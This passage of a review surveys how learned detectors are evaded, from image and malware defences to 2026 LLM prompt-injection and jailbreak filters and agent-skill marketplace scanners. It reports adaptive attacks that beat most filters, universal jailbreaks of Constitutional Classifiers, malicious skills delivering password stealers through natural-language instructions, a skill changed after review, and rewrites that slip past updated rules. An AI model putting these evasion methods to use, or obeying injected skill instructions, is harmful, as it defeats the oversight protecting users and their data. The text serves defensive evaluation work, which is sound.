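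In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated them all with new attacks that took each detector into account. Properties that had seemed common to all adversarial examples were present only in those produced by earlier attacks. Tong and colleagues found much the same error in PDF detectors, which relied on habits of existing attackers that an attack didn't require.

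Many attacks on image programs use a gradient, a calculation of how the program's output would respond to a small change in each input number. Attackers use it to choose which changes to make. Some defences appeared strong because they made this calculation fail or give useless answers, even though harmful changes still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven. It concluded that a defence has to withstand "not only existing attacks but also future attacks".

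By then researchers knew they should test defences against adaptive attackers, but this was difficult to do well. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the defences' inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Often those attacks had not targeted the defence's weakest part. Once an attack has failed, a defence's inventor has little reason to keep looking for one that works, which is one argument for having somebody else do the testing.

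In an adaptive evaluation, the attacks depend on the detector. Tong and colleagues write them as O(h), where h is the detector and O is the attacker's method. Changing h therefore changes the attacks, so the old result no longer applies. A company that updates its LLM reviewer has to generate new attacks against the new version, instead of replaying the ones that defeated the previous version.

In such a test, the attacker should know how the defence works, unless the tester has good reason to think it will stay secret, and should design the attack for that defence. The tester should also report the false-positive rate. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, which proves that a weakness exists. Xu and colleagues warned that a detector that resisted their search might not be robust, because a skilled person could make changes that a random search would never find. Researchers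 have since applied these rules to text filters for language models.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson, Fabio Pierazzi and three colleagues raised an objection in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the six researchers could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. They did not doubt that attackers could evade detectors. Anderson had helped design the evasion competition, and Pierazzi had led the study of Android apps.

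The objection is particularly strong for software that detects intrusions in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker can't inspect such a detector and that its operators don't let outsiders send it queries. The features of network traffic also depend closely on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Most defences against gradient attacks therefore have large drawbacks and little benefit there. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the detector are a more practical threat.

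But much of the evidence against learned detectors does not depend on gradients. Xu and colleagues' search used only scores, and CERT/CC expected unsophisticated attackers to be able to use Skylight's method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could use a strategy similar to its gradient-based attack by trial and error. It also found that enlarging its gradient-based search beyond a certain point brought limited gains, so more computing power does not always produce a much better attack.

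The objection does change what the results mean. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge and unlimited attempts measures what an attacker could achieve. To forecast losses, a defender also needs to know what real attackers can see and how much effort each attempt takes. The lack of known gradient attacks is harder to interpret, because defenders can seldom tell from a malicious file how its author found a version that passed. Attackers also have little reason to try anything more elaborate while simpler methods work, so what they do now is weak evidence that a detector could withstand more elaborate attacks.

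## 2022 to 2026: text filters for language models, and how they are tested

Early developers of products built on large language models often tried to prevent misuse by adding warnings to the prompt. Attackers soon learned to override these warnings with their own instructions. A separate reviewer seemed more promising because it could check a text before the main model acted on it. But many of these reviewers learned from examples, as malware detectors had, so a good score on old attacks might again be a poor guide to performance once attackers adapted.

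### Small classifiers and prompted judges

A small trained classifier learns to tell known attacks from harmless text, much as a learned malware detector does with files. One version of Meta's PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes it small enough for a company to run on every email or web page that an agent reads.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text and a description of what to look for. Developers can change its rules by rewriting the description, and a large model can take more of the context into account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive version, in which Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation right after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted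 judge considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement between the two reviewers, so a harmful conversation that neither flagged does not count as a miss.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose a design between these two by giving a large language model extra training only to classify. They argued that this training let them correct weaknesses systematically, and that a specialised model needs less computing power than a prompted one.

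### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Research on images had shown by 2020 that a defence needs to be tested against attackers who know about it. Many developers of language model defences still tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight agent defences they tested, with an attack success rate above 50% each time.

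In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues released a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of its members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for image programs. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

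Three of the twelve defences used special wording in the prompt, three gave the protected model extra training, four were stand-alone filters, and two relied on a test meant to stay hidden from the attacker. Developers had first reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked, and used the best ones to write new ones. The researchers did this in four ways: using the model's gradients to choose which words to change, training an attacking model on its own results, having a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, and inviting people to write attacks. They found gradients unreliable for text and used them against only one defence, so the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients hardly applies here.

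The researchers tested the four filters with the third method, automated search, on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent comes across injected instructions. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The table shows the results when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Users' tasks completed |
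|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard gives the clearest example of a misleading static evaluation, since it stopped the fixed attack every time but the adaptive one less than a third of the time. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely stopped even the fixed attack, so adaptation explains only part of their poor results. PIGuard resisted attacks better than they did, but with it in place the agent completed little more than half as many of its users' tasks as before. Nobody knows how much of that resistance would remain if its developers lowered the false-positive rate to a level users would accept.

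The success rate also depended on which model the agent used. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

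### An attacker with few tries

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails a payload to someone's assistant gets neither, and may never learn whether the assistant read the message.

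The query counts allow a rough estimate of what such a stranger could do. Suppose every query has the same chance of success, the search eventually beats a share S of the cases, and half of its successes come within m queries. The chance of succeeding within k queries is then

S × (1 − 0.5^(k/m))

With five tries, this gives 23% without a filter, 14% with PromptGuard and 5% with PIGuard. These figures are probably too high for an attacker's first tries, because the search improved with feedback. A filter that almost always fails against an attacker who keeps trying may still block most attempts by one who gives up early. Nasr and colleagues likewise call filters limited but useful against unsophisticated attacks.

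The contest results also suggest that single attempts usually fail. With PromptGuard in place, 1% to 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model. For five of the six models, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how much they had practised.

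Limited tries offer less protection when an attacker can send one payload to thousands of agents, because a 5% success rate may then be enough. They also offer less protection when attackers can download the filter and practise in private, as criminals did with antivirus scanners. Keeping the defence secret helps only somewhat. Against MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden test, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full description.

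### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published far better results for filters that cover a few dangerous subjects. These filters deal with jailbreaks, not prompt injection, but attackers similarly keep rewriting a text until the reviewer lets it through.

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model used the rules to write harmful and harmless questions and answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained one classifier on questions and another on answers. The answer classifier scores an answer as it is written and can stop it partway through.

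In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody found one, but that the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

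An improved version was much more practical. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. However, people spent their 3,000 hours testing the stricter prototype, so the result of that testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

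The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers on what it found. Such a filter may therefore last longer than a week in normal use.

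### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, or have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The new "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the researchers put a check that needs less compute in front of it.

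The cheaper check passes suspicious exchanges on instead of refusing them, so it can afford many false alarms. If it costs c₁ per exchange, the second classifier costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

In the first two-stage version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average compute was 0.43 c₂. The final version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the average fell to about 0.055 c₂, an eighth as much. The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the second classifier, so the system averages their scores for the exchanges the probe passes on.

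| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The system refused 1 query in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals was lower.

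The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. At the rate for the oldest system in the table, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If weaknesses turn up independently, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the final system were no more secure than the oldest. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

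Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful automated attack in February 2026, a month after the final system's results appeared.

Evasion also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% when working under two of the disguises that attackers used. This is a serious drawback for someone who needs accurate instructions for a weapon, but probably less of one for someone writing a natural-language payload, because forwarding a document takes little scientific reasoning.

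### Is a short list of forbidden subjects easier to guard?

The best direct evidence comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker's team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The talk attributes improved safeguards to companies' targeted investment in measures such as separate classifiers, not to more capable models. The thirtyfold difference may therefore reflect how much effort developers put into biology as much as how narrow the subject is.

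Filtering a narrow subject should still be easier, because developers can list what is forbidden and generate examples just on either side of the line. The forbidden knowledge also has to appear in the answer in some form, which gives the reviewer a second chance to catch it. Developers cannot write such a list for prompt injection, because the same instruction can be legitimate from the user and an attack from a stranger. Nasr and colleagues noted that many successful payloads were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user, so a filter could not flag them without raising many more false alarms.

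Cybersecurity lies somewhere between these cases. Legitimate work such as debugging and taking malware apart resembles the work of an attacker. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers for dangerous uses in cybersecurity, and published a list of what they should and should not block. SecurityBrief UK reported that these classifiers have a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block some harmless requests when they can't clearly establish that a request is safe. Franco (2026) looked at harm much more broadly, testing Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. After hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, Franco concluded that sustained pressure could still reliably break both models.

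The tests of Constitutional Classifiers also defined failure narrowly. Willison was disappointed that the first bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still expose a gap. Anthropic reasoned that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. That reasoning fits weapons well but not prompt injection, where a thief may need only one payload to work once.

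A partial failure can matter for a jailbreak filter too. In June 2026 the US government ordered access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 suspended, citing national security. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially "narrow, non-universal". Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic responded to a researcher's separate claim by saying that overcoming the model's own refusals did not switch off the classifiers, and that the examples contained nothing of real use to an attacker.

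By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in that headline applies to training the next model, a separate decision that Rojas (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

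The company that paused had some of the best published results for filters on a short list of subjects, yet it decided that those filters were not yet adequate. Holding back products is expensive, so the decision is more convincing than a developer's ordinary admission that no filter is perfect. The pause is not evidence that the filters had become worse, because the required standard rises with the harm a model could help someone do. It also concerns users who misuse Claude, not strangers who inject instructions.

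### Who reports adaptive tests

Developers differ in whether they now test their filters against adaptive attackers. According to Nasr and colleagues, Meta's published tests of PromptGuard and the tests in xAI's model card for Grok 4, both from 2025, used fixed sets of known attacks. They cite Google DeepMind's 2025 report on defending Gemini as an example of automated search for attacks.

Academic filters from 2026 vary just as much. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes PromptSentinel-X, which scored 98.49% on a fixed set of 465 items, making about seven mistakes. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests its filter on kinds of attack that were missing from the training data. This test is harder, but the attacks still don't adapt to the filter. The filter caught none of the 60 prompts from one attack family at its normal threshold and all 60 at a much more sensitive one.

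Two other academic teams did report attacks that respond to the defence. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the attacks used feedback from the filter, and the new filter held up while Meta's Prompt Guard did badly. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports two tests. One added standard injected instructions to jailbreaks, so it hardly responded to the defence. In the other, a language model reworded jailbreaks to look less like those in the filter's database. More of them got past the database check, but the filter as a whole detected them at least as well as before. However, the rewording targeted only the database check, and an attack on the whole filter might have gone differently. Tramèr and colleagues found the same shortcoming in tests of image defences in 2020.

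Companies that test other people's models may also rely on known attacks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks, replayed old ones against three Claude models. Of these, 130 still worked against Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. This shows progress against known attacks, but 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it could try many new ones.

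| Group | Filter or model | Threat | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | PromptSentinel-X | Prompt injection | Fixed |
| Academic | *Reflex-Guard* | Jailbreaks | Fixed, including unfamiliar kinds |
| Academic | *SelfGrader* | Jailbreaks | Adaptive, by its developers |
| Academic | *GuardrailAgent* | Jailbreaks | Partly adaptive, by its developers |
| Academic | PIGuard | Prompt injection | Fixed; later adaptive, by Nasr and colleagues |
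| Vendor | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Fixed; later adaptive, by Nasr and colleagues |
| Vendor | Protect AI and Model Armor | Prompt injection | Adaptive, by Nasr and colleagues |
| Vendor | Claude models tested by 0DIN | Jailbreaks | Fixed |
| Laboratory | Grok 4 | Jailbreaks or prompt injection | Fixed |
| Laboratory | Gemini | Prompt injection | Automated search, by its developers |
| Laboratory | Constitutional Classifiers | Jailbreaks about weapons | Adaptive, by paid outsiders |
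| Laboratory | Claude in a web browser | Prompt injection | Adaptive and automated, by its developers |

The table's examples are not a survey, but they show two patterns. First, academic developers who ran adaptive tests on their own filters reported good results, whereas outsiders who attacked four injection filters got past each one most of the time when the agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is loose because the filters and threats differ, but it fits the argument for having outsiders do the testing. Second, the tests by paid outsiders that went well for the defender all concerned a short list of forbidden subjects.

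New filters also appear much faster than anyone tests them in this way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* counts thirteen works on overlapping problems from April to July 2026. Nasr and colleagues needed fourteen researchers, three kinds of automated attack and a contest with hundreds of participants to examine twelve defences.

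## 2026: scanning marketplaces for agent skills

Of all the text that LLM reviewers check, agent skills most resemble the programs that antivirus companies scan. A skill has a hash, a version and a named publisher, and thousands of people may install the same copy. A marketplace can keep every submission, scan it again when its reviewer improves, and stop offering it, while an email assistant can do little of this. Early in 2026, criminals began using skills to deliver ordinary password-stealing malware.

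### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, publishing on ClawHub took only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account one week old, according to the security company Snyk. The marketplace did not review skills or require publishers to sign them. An attacker who lost an account could try again with a new one in about a week, so losing accounts did little to deter repeated attempts. The marketplace was also growing too fast for people to check submissions. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the report of Snyk's survey by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, shows that few new skills appeared until mid-January, but several hundred a day were arriving by early February.

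On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that Code Insight had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. Some only had careless faults, such as passwords left in the code. Others were deliberate attacks, including all 314 skills from one publisher, which posed as tools for tasks such as tracking finances and analysing social media.

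One of the 314 skills claimed to work with Yahoo Finance. It contained almost no code and nothing that antivirus scanners could match to known malware, so no engine flagged it. But its setup instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere. Several antivirus products recognised the Windows version of that program, and 16 recognised the Mac version, a variant of a well-known password stealer. Code Insight caught the skill by reading the instructions.

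OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, as The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports, and ClawHub began the automated review and daily rescanning that it still uses. Malicious skills kept turning up. On 25 June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new group that included two password stealers for Macs. Such reports show that some attacks got through, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because they leave out the skills that the reviewer blocked.

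VirusTotal also offers checks that run inside the agent, where it is much more cautious about blocking. It said in June that users could set these checks to block a file outright only if the file's exact hash was already on record as malicious. This rule should cause very few false alarms, but it can stop only exact copies of known malicious files.

### How common malicious skills are

Published counts of malicious skills differ so much that they can't all be measures of the same thing. The largest comes from the antivirus company ESET's summary of the first half of 2026, which appears in Brownie2019's *ESET tracks rise in malicious AI skills and adaptable malware*. The most recent is in VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026).

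| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal, February | over 3,016 | hundreds | roughly 10% or more |
| ESET, January to June | nearly 900,000 | thousands | about 1% or less |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

VirusTotal's October count covers skills that people and companies submitted, and they may be more likely to submit a skill they distrust. Snyk scanned a copy of almost the whole marketplace and counted a skill as malicious only after its researchers had checked it by hand. Snyk's February total is still smaller than the number VirusTotal attributed to one publisher that month. Snyk merged different versions of the same skill, which may explain part of the gap.

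When malicious skills are rarer, a larger share of the alarms that people have to handle are false. A reviewer that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would be right in about 92% of its alarms on VirusTotal's October collection, but in at most about a third of its alarms on ESET's.

Results also depend on what a scanner counts as a problem. In Snyk's survey, 534 skills had at least one issue that the scanner rated critical, and people confirmed 76 as malicious, or one in seven. At least eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published its results. The 76 were not all separate attacks, since the same skill often reappeared under a new name or publisher, and one party used a program to generate more than 40 skills on the same pattern. Counts of malware files also overstated the number of separate attacks when servers gave every visitor a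 different copy.

In October, VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of its 6,637 malicious skills. The payloads in that 62% were instructions in ordinary language. In February, Snyk's scanner had found malicious code patterns in every skill that its researchers confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. Attackers may have moved from code to prose between February and October, but the two companies may also have defined malicious code differently, since a skill with no program of its own can still include instructions for the agent to run a command.

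VirusTotal found that only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid their instructions from people who opened the file. In most of the others, anyone who read the whole file could have seen the malicious part, though its author sometimes made it look routine. This suggests that most attackers did not need to try very hard. But the figure is a minimum, and the count excludes any skill that fooled VirusTotal's own analysis.

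### A skill that changed after its review

In June 2026 the security firm AIR got a skill that contained nothing malicious past every scanner it tried, including products from Cisco and Nvidia, according to Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The skill helped users design a web page and referred the agent to documentation on an outside site that AIR controlled. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, and then changed the content of the outside site.

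AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The altered content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. In September, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraced the experiment through public records on GitHub, including the review of the skill and the skill file, which was still online. The records support AIR's account of how the skill was accepted better than they support its figure of 26,000 agents.

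A more accurate reviewer would not have solved this problem, because neither the skill nor the documentation contained an attack when the scanners examined the skill. A one-time review cannot detect changes made afterward. ClawHub's daily rescans would not necessarily help, because the skill's files, and therefore its hash, stay the same. A marketplace could rescan the linked pages too, but an agent might still read a page that had changed since the last scan. Testing tools such as SkillDetonate, which check an agent's behavior instead of the text, would also miss later changes if they ran only before approval.

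A marketplace could instead treat any skill that depends on outside content as a risk. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, about 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside code or instructions that could alter their behaviour, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Blocking every skill that did so would have removed about 115 skills, including roughly 16 of the 76 malicious ones. A broader rule against any skill that reads untrusted outside content would have removed about 700 skills, including roughly 41 of the malicious ones. Many of the other 660 or so were probably useful because they looked things up.

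Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. The agent would then read the same text the reviewer approved, although the documentation would go out of date between versions. Some popular skills do the opposite. One, for the website Moltbook, runs every few hours without supervision and downloads its instructions again each time, so whoever runs the website can change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill.

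Real attackers have also changed skills after publishing them. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a finding by the security company Zenity Labs. Attackers had published copies of existing skills on skills.sh, another marketplace, and later added code to them that stole passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but download figures can be inflated, so there may have been fewer victims. In this case the skills themselves changed, so a marketplace that reviewed every update could have caught the added code. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users still had to delete their installed copies by hand.

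### Pattern-based scanners and language models

Kim, Song and Shin (2026), in *SkillMutator*, tested how well scanners recognise an attack that is present in the files, which AIR's experiment did not. A language model acted as the attacker, adding an attack to each of 17 official Anthropic skills in several different ways. Each attack depended on the skill's instructions and scripts together, so a scanner that examined only one of them could miss it. Three scanners then checked the result. If any of them detected the attack, the model received the scanners' findings and tried again, up to five attempts in all.

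Three OpenAI models each served as the writer, producing 187 final cases in total. The table gives each scanner's detection rate for each writer's cases. The last column shows how many of the 17 original skills, with no attack added, the scanner flagged for at least one problem.

| Scanner | GPT-4o-mini's cases | GPT-5.4-mini's cases | GPT-5.4's cases | Original skills with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
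| skill-security-scan | 2.1% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 9 of 17 |
| SkillScan | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 16.7% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 9.5% | 23.7% | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.2% | 71.4% | 79.0% | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 17 of 17 |

The first two scanners rely on fixed rules and missed nearly everything. The writer had seen the rules of skill-security-scan, so Kim and colleagues consider that scanner's results a lower bound. SkillScan was not used in the rewriting, but it did even worse.

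Kim and colleagues group Snyk's scanner with the rule-based tools, although it also uses LLM judges. It caught 9–17% of cases in their study, compared with 90–100% in Snyk's own survey. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Kim and colleagues counted only new high-severity findings. But one would also expect a scanner to catch less in an adaptive evaluation than in a static one.

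Kim and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the relative strength of writer and reviewer, and that only a comparably capable reviewer can reliably catch a strong writer's attacks. Their results are good evidence that the reviewer's capability matters. On cases written by GPT-5.4, the detection rate rose from 23.7% to 79.0% with a more capable reviewer, and to 86.8% when GPT-5.4 itself was the reviewer.

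It is less clear how much the choice of writer matters. GPT-5.4 caught about the same share of cases from each of the three writers, and the weakest reviewer had more trouble with cases by GPT-5.4-mini than with those by the larger model. None of the writers was more capable than the best reviewer, so the results don't show how that reviewer would do against a stronger writer. This matters in practice because marketplaces have to keep costs down, while an attacker who needs only a few skills can afford a slower and more capable model. In February, Code Insight was using Gemini 3 Flash, a model chosen for fast analysis. Experiments on whether more computing power favours attack or defence are also relevant.

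Rewriting helped the attacker somewhat. With GPT-5.4 as the writer, the LLM scanner's detection rate fell from 92.1% to 85.5% after the first rewrite and changed little after later ones. But the attacker had only five attempts, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed hundreds of queries for each case.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters on 1,219 attacks that GPT-5.4 had added to other skills. Training raised the model's detection rate on GPT-5.4's test cases from 17.1% to 88.2%, and it caught one more case than GPT-5.4 itself did. Checking 900,000 skills once would cost about $3,700 with the small model and $25,000 with GPT-5.4, so a large marketplace could afford either.

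The comparison favours the small model, because the same writer and method produced both its training attacks and the test cases. The rewriting process also adapted the attacks to the three scanners but not to the small model. Because the model can run on an ordinary company's own hardware, an attacker with a copy could test skills against it in private, as malware authors did with antivirus scanners.

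### False alarms on legitimate skills

The 86.8% is difficult to interpret because, as the last column of the table shows, every language model reported problems in every original skill. GPT-5.4 listed an average of 9.6 per skill. A marketplace that blocked any skill with a finding would have rejected all 17 of Anthropic's official skills. In the attack tests, GPT-5.4 got credit if its report mentioned the added attack, so 86.8% is the rate at which it reported the added attacks, and there is no ordinary false-positive rate to compare it with.

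Kim and colleagues inspected the findings on the original skills and considered them real weaknesses, such as loading code from an outside website. They may well be right, but a weakness that an attacker could exploit is not evidence that the skill's author is malicious. Somebody still has to decide which of a dozen accurate findings justify blocking a skill.

The small model has a more useful false-positive figure, with eight unsupported alarms on 100 ClawHub skills labelled clean. It also flagged 73 of 100 skills that ClawHub had labelled suspicious, including a larger share of those rated more severe. If 2% of skills were malicious and the scanner performed at these rates, about one alarm in six would be correct. The test may underestimate the scanner, because ClawHub had already removed the worst skills from its public catalogue.

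Fixed rules can produce just as many false alarms. Of the 309 findings that skill-security-scan reported on Anthropic's skills, 190 were in a single skill. Alfred and Bob ran the scanner with its language model mode switched off, so their 269 false alarms also came from fixed rules, and their test didn't measure how many that mode would have dismissed.

### A measured round of the race

A marketplace can update its reviewer after a miss, and attackers can then rewrite their payloads again. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured one such exchange, using instructions injected into files, search results and web pages rather than marketplace skills. The sequence of block, rewrite and update is the same.

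The CAITLYN defence first checks text with fixed rules and sends whatever passes to a language model. When the defence misses an attack, a language model proposes new detection rules, and a program tests each one on examples. A rule must match every example of the new attack and flag at most one of five harmless texts. A later filter removes rules that are still too broad. All four rules that survived the main experiment were patterns that run without a language model, so CAITLYN had in effect automated the signature writing that antivirus analysts do.

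Before the update, attacks succeeded in 77% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the agent. The four new rules lowered this to between 38.5% and 39.5%. Liang and colleagues then let an attacker read the rules and try to rewrite 113 cases that the updated defence had blocked on one agent, OpenClaw. The attacker had five tries at each case, learned after each one whether the rewrite had passed, and had to keep the attack's original target.

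The attacker could not rewrite 50 of the cases, because they contained target text that the attack needed and the rules recognised. Within five tries, 38 of the other 63 got through, which is 60% of the cases it could rewrite and 34% of the total. Liang and colleagues gave the 38 successful versions back to CAITLYN, which caught all of them after one further update. The false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

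The update was based on the same 38 versions it then caught, so the result doesn't show that it would catch new rewrites. Liang and colleagues tested generalisation separately by introducing nine families of attack one after another. Four new rules raised detection of cases CAITLYN had not learned from, but only from 16% to 30%. The rise in false positives is also uncertain. Every false-positive rate in the paper's detection-only tests is a multiple of 0.4%, which would fit a test set of 250 harmless texts. If so, the update raised the number of false alarms from one to five.

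### What repeated rounds might do

If every update added 1.6 percentage points to the false-positive rate, as this one did, and brought the detection rate back to 95%, most alarms would soon be false, assuming 2% of items are malicious.

| Updates | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 83% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 49% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 19% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 11% |

In this pessimistic case, the defender detects each new round of attacks but ends up with a reviewer that nobody would want to use. The trend need not continue, though. In the test with nine families of attack, the false-positive rate stayed at 1.6% throughout, although those attacks did not adapt to the new rules. CAITLYN also lowers the score of rules that cause false alarms and can retire rules that go unused. Antivirus companies accumulated millions of signatures without blocking most legitimate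 software, partly because each signature matched something very specific. But specific rules are also the easiest to evade, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own.

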